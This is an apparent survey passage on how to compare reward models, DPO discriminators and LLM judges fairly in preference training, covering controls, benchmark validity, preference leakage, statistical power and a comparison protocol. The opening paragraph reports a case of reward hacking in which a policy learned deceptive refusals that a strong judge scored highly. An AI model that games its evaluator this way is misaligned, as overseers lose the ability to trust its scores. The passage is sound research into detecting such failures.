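The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle into a less visible form of reward hacking. Even regular labels from a strong model may not prevent this. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, gpt-oss-120b gave the deceptive refusals high marks, so retraining the small judges on those marks would have reinforced the mistake. People discovered the problem by reading the responses.

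## How can discriminators be compared fairly?

A fair comparison changes the discriminator and keeps everything else that could affect the result the same. Few published comparisons do this. Often the starting model, the gold labels or the amount of training also differs, which can make the worse discriminator look better. Even with identical training, the worse discriminator can score higher if the evaluator is related to one of the candidates, or if there are too few test pairs or training runs.

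### What has to stay the same

All the discriminators should start from the same model. Otherwise, one built on a larger or better-trained model may win regardless of its scoring formula. Comparing a 235B LLM judge with an 8B reward model mostly tests size, so a comparison of designs also needs a judge built from the same starting model as the others.

Each discriminator should get the same number of gold labels, from the same source and collected at the same times. Timing matters because a few labels on fresh responses can be more useful than many old ones. A reward model that receives new labels during training would probably beat a DPO copy that doesn't, even if the two formulas were equally good.

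The policies should also receive the same number of updates. In one D2PO test, the final score ranged from 2.1 to 16.2 depending only on the number of passes over each gold batch. Singhal and colleagues found that four passes worked best on the synthetic tasks but two were better in chat. Because no single setting is neutral, it is safer to compare whole training curves than final scores. Ties can also make the number of updates unequal. If an LLM judge ties on 15% of pairs and a reward model on none, the policy trained with the judge gets 15% fewer updates from the same responses, unless the developer samples more to compensate.

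Unequal tuning can bias a comparison in ways that are hard to spot. When Lin and colleagues tried various settings on Gemma-7B, the explicit reward model's best accuracy was 0.9 points above the DPO model's best, but 3.3 points above the DPO model's worst. A study that tuned only the reward model could have reported the larger gap. Choosing the best of many settings also inflates measured accuracy. If 20 equally good settings made independent errors on 200 validation pairs, the best would look almost 6 points more accurate than it really is. Each discriminator should therefore be tuned with the same number of tries, and the final test should use pairs that weren't used for tuning.

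Comparing discriminators after the same number of updates measures the quality of their labels but ignores how much computation each label takes. The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback needs roughly 11 times as much computation per label as an 8B reward model. Even if the judge gave a slightly better policy after the same number of updates, the reward model might give a better one for the same total compute, because it could label many more pairs. Comparing at equal compute measures how good a policy a developer can get from a given computing budget.

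Small scoring details can matter just as much. For instance, whether the DPO models won on *RM-Bench* depended on whether the scoring included the reference model.

### What each yardstick can show

| Yardstick | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a fixed benchmark | How well a discriminator ranks a known set of responses | Mistakes on the policy's own responses |
| Accuracy on current on-policy pairs | The quality of the labels that training uses | Whether the mistakes all favour the same kind of response |
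| Best-of-N selection | Whether the highest-scoring responses are good | Rare responses that training could make common |
| Trained policy, known scoring rule | The real effect on the policy | Whether the result holds for open-ended tasks |
| Trained policy, gold judge | The effect on open-ended tasks, at low cost | Flaws that the judge shares with the discriminator |
| Trained policy, human votes | What people prefer | Small differences, and errors that voters don't notice |

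On-policy accuracies are hard to compare because each discriminator trains a different policy and so labels different pairs. If one policy's two responses to a prompt have become almost identical, its discriminator has harder pairs to label and scores lower, even though it hasn't got worse. Researchers can avoid this by saving pairs from every policy and having every discriminator label all of them.

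Best-of-N selection gives an early warning of reward hacking. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) tested reward models by having them choose from sets of 1 to 32 responses to problems with checkable answers. On a coding benchmark, many reward models eventually chose worse responses as the sets grew, because a larger set is more likely to contain a response that the reward model overrates. But best-of-N selection can miss rare kinds of response that reinforcement learning can still make common. A kind with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in only about 0.3% of sets of 32.

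Frick and colleagues also ran one of the best-controlled tests with human votes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine published reward models scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one. The rejected response came from a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for every reward model. After DPO on each of the nine datasets, the policies went on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' responses. Visitors cast 12,190 votes. The table shows how far each policy's Arena score ended up above or below the starting model's:

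| Reward model that labelled the pairs | Change in Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | +38 |
| Athene-RM-8B | +31 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | +26 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | +22 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | +11 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | −5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | −6 |

Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, failed to improve the policy. The best policy scored 44 points more than the worst, so it would win about 56% of votes between them. The 95% interval for each policy's score extends about 9 points either way, so even this many votes aren't enough to separate neighbouring policies. The intervals also don't include variation between training runs. The reward models had different starting models and training data, so the experiment helps a developer choose which one to download, but doesn't show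 which design is best.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Training a policy for every candidate takes a lot of compute, so a benchmark that predicted the results would be useful. In the Arena experiment, the best predictor was label accuracy on earlier human votes. Its Pearson correlation with the policies' scores was 0.77, whereas the correlation for RewardBench scores was negative. Accuracy may predict better here than in PPO experiments because DPO uses only the ranking of responses.

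The correlation of 0.77 is probably too high, though. It is based on nine reward models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it is among the highest of the many correlations that Frick and colleagues calculated. The benchmark's votes also came from the same website as the votes on the policies.

*RM-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between its scores and the performance of policies trained with PPO, compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. These p-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably four reward models on three kinds of task (maths, code and safety). Results for the same reward model on different tasks aren't independent, so this is weak evidence that *RM-Bench* is the better predictor.

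Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can tell which response suits a particular user. Both responses in a pair are of good general quality, but only one meets that user's stated needs. They used six explicit reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO, with a 0.5B policy, and a 32B Qwen model judged how well the results met each user's needs. The table gives averages over three subject areas:

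| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six reward models, neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of at least 0.89. Ma and colleagues still conclude that the benchmark is a faithful predictor, because two older personalised benchmarks did worse.

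One reward model accounts for most of the mismatch. InternLM2-1.8B was by far the least accurate on the benchmark but came second in both uses. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.7 and 0.9. Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by noting that each accuracy comes from about a thousand pairs per subject area. This makes the accuracies fairly precise, but it doesn't make up for having only six reward models.

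Discriminators with similar benchmark scores can also produce opposite training outcomes. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8B policy with each of two LLM judges of comparable accuracy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise found that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than its RewardBench score. Training with its 7B reward model tended to make responses longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72B model.

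*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes a way to get more data points with fewer resources. Each reward model serves in turn as the gold standard for all the others, so ten reward models give 90 combinations. These 90 results aren't independent, and the method would miss flaws common to all ten models.

### When the evaluator is related to the labeller

A judge that grades the trained policies can favour one discriminator for reasons unrelated to quality. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, describe three ways in which the model that produces training data can be related to the model that judges the result:

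- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as GPT.

To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

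If a student's win rate is $a$ according to its own teacher and $b$ according to the rival's teacher, its bias is

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}.$$

The leakage score is the average for the two students. If each wins 60% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other teacher, the score is 20%.

The score for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%, and for GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. A score near zero doesn't prove that the judges are fair, since GPT-4o and Llama may have the same preferences.

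Li and colleagues then varied the relationship and the training method, using GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral students:

| Relationship and training method | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, fine-tuning on its answers | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 10.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
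| Same family, different series | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Same model, DPO on its labels | 7.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Same model, its answers only as examples in the prompt | −4.2 | −1.1 | −2.7 |

The DPO result is the most relevant to choosing a discriminator, because in that experiment the related model supplied labels instead of answers. A score of 5.2% means the win rates that the two judges give the same policy differ by about 5 points. This may be partly noise, since another score in the table is −2.7%. But many published differences between discriminators are smaller than 5 points, so leakage of this size could change which discriminator scores higher.

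Much of the bias seems to come from style. The judges did no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, yet a small classifier could tell which student had written an answer 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to neutralise their style roughly halved the score for GPT and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Suppose a study trains one policy on labels from GPT-4o and another on labels from an explicit reward model, then uses a different GPT model to grade both. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels may have an unfair advantage. If the reward model had learned from GPT-4o's labels, the policy trained on its labels would share some of that advantage. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) deals with this by using one judge for training and a different one for evaluation, with no information passing between them.

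A judge's rank can also depend on which model wrote the test pairs. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked 21 LLM judges on conversations written by GPT-5.5, then repeated the test with conversations written by Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third. The other judges' ranks hardly changed.

### How many pairs and training runs are enough?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions it could have contained. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs is then

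$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a discriminator has an accuracy of 75% on 200 pairs, the standard error is 3.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 69% to 81%. Two hundred pairs are too few to distinguish it from a discriminator with 72% accuracy.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5% significance level, a study with a separate sample for each discriminator needs

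$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

pairs per discriminator. For 72% and 75%, that is about 3,400.

If both discriminators label the same pairs, the study usually needs fewer. Any pair on which they agree adds nothing to the difference between them, because they are both right or both wrong. If they disagree on a share $D$ of the pairs, the term in square brackets becomes $D - (p_1-p_2)^2$. The study needs gold labels only for the disagreements:

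| Share of pairs labelled differently | Pairs needed | Gold labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (independent errors) | 3,400 | 1,320 |
| 30% | 2,600 | 780 |
| 20% | 1,700 | 350 |
| 10% | 860 | 90 |

A developer can measure $D$ before paying for any gold labels. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that on many benchmarks the variance of the difference between two models is about $p(1-p)$, half of what it would be if their errors were independent. If this also holds for discriminators, about 1,700 pairs are enough.

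These figures assume one pair per prompt. If each prompt supplies $m$ pairs whose errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With five pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 pairs are equivalent to about 455 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

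Comparing four discriminators involves six pairwise tests, which makes a false winner more likely. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by six and raises the number of pairs needed from 1,700 to about 2,700. Such corrections can change conclusions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing evaluations, found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in a public comparison weren't significant after correction.

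Trained policies also differ from run to run, and more test prompts won't remove this variation. Melikidze and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.3 points between random seeds. With that much variation, detecting a half-point difference takes about seven runs per discriminator, and three runs are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 points or more.

A better analysis can detect a difference between runs that a simpler one misses. Wang analyzed two runs from the same checkpoint, tested on 500 coding problems. An unpaired comparison found no meaningful difference. Comparing the runs problem by problem gave a z-score of 1.7, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5, above the usual threshold of 1.96. This shows that the two policies differ, but not that the same method would do better again with another seed.

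### A protocol for comparing four designs

The following protocol compares a self-discriminator, a separate DPO copy, an explicit reward model and an LLM judge.

1. Choose one task with a known scoring rule and one open-ended task with gold labels from people or a strong model. Decide in advance on the main outcome and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Start the policy and all the discriminators from one model without preference training, and train them on the same 2,000 gold pairs. If an off-the-shelf judge is a realistic option, add it as a fifth candidate.
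3. Try the same number of settings for each design, including the policy's learning rate, and choose between them on separate validation prompts.
4. Train each policy on the same prompts in the same order, with two responses per prompt and the same number of usable silver pairs. At fixed intervals, collect gold labels for randomly chosen pairs and train the policy and its discriminator on them. Choosing the least certain pairs would give each discriminator a different kind of gold data.
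5. Save pairs from every policy at several points in training, one pair per prompt, and have every discriminator label them all. Collect gold labels wherever any two discriminators disagree. Add 200 randomly chosen pairs from the rest, to catch mistakes that all the discriminators make.
6. Grade the policies with the scoring rule on the first task. On the open-ended task, use a judge from a family that supplied neither gold labels nor a discriminator, along with blind human votes. Read at least 100 responses from each policy too, since even a strong judge can be deceived. Choose checkpoints by the same rule for every design.
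7. Repeat everything with seven random seeds. As a check, run one design twice under different names, with new seeds. If the analysis finds a clear difference between the two, something is probably wrong with it.
8. Report the results at equal updates and at equal compute. Call two designs equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for their difference is smaller than the difference chosen in step 1.

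The comparison takes a manageable amount of compute on small models. A D2PO run used at most three GPUs, for about 2.5 hours with a 125M policy and 18 hours with a 7B one. Seven runs of each of four designs would therefore take up to about 210 GPU-hours with the 125M policy and 1,500 with the 7B one, before tuning. But the 7B runs lasted only 200 steps, compared with 2,000 for the small ones, and reward hacking may take more than 200 steps to appear. It makes sense to do the long runs on a small model first. The self-discriminator should stay in the larger runs even if it performs worse than the others in the small ones, because Singhal and colleagues tested it only on policies of up to 1.3B parameters.
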